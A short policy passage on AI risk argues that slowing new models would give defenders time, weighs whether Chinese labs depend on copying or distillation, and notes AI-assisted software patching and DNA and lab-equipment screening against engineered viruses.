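Slowing the development of new models would give defenders more time between one level of capability and the next. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have less to copy or steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from distillation, which is disputed.

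AI could also help defenders adapt faster by helping programmers find flaws and write and test patches, which might cut 11 months to a few weeks for well-run software. But preparing for an engineered virus could take years, much longer than any likely delay in the spread of a model, so governments would have to rely more on checks on DNA and laboratory equipment, and keep improving those checks after the model has spread.
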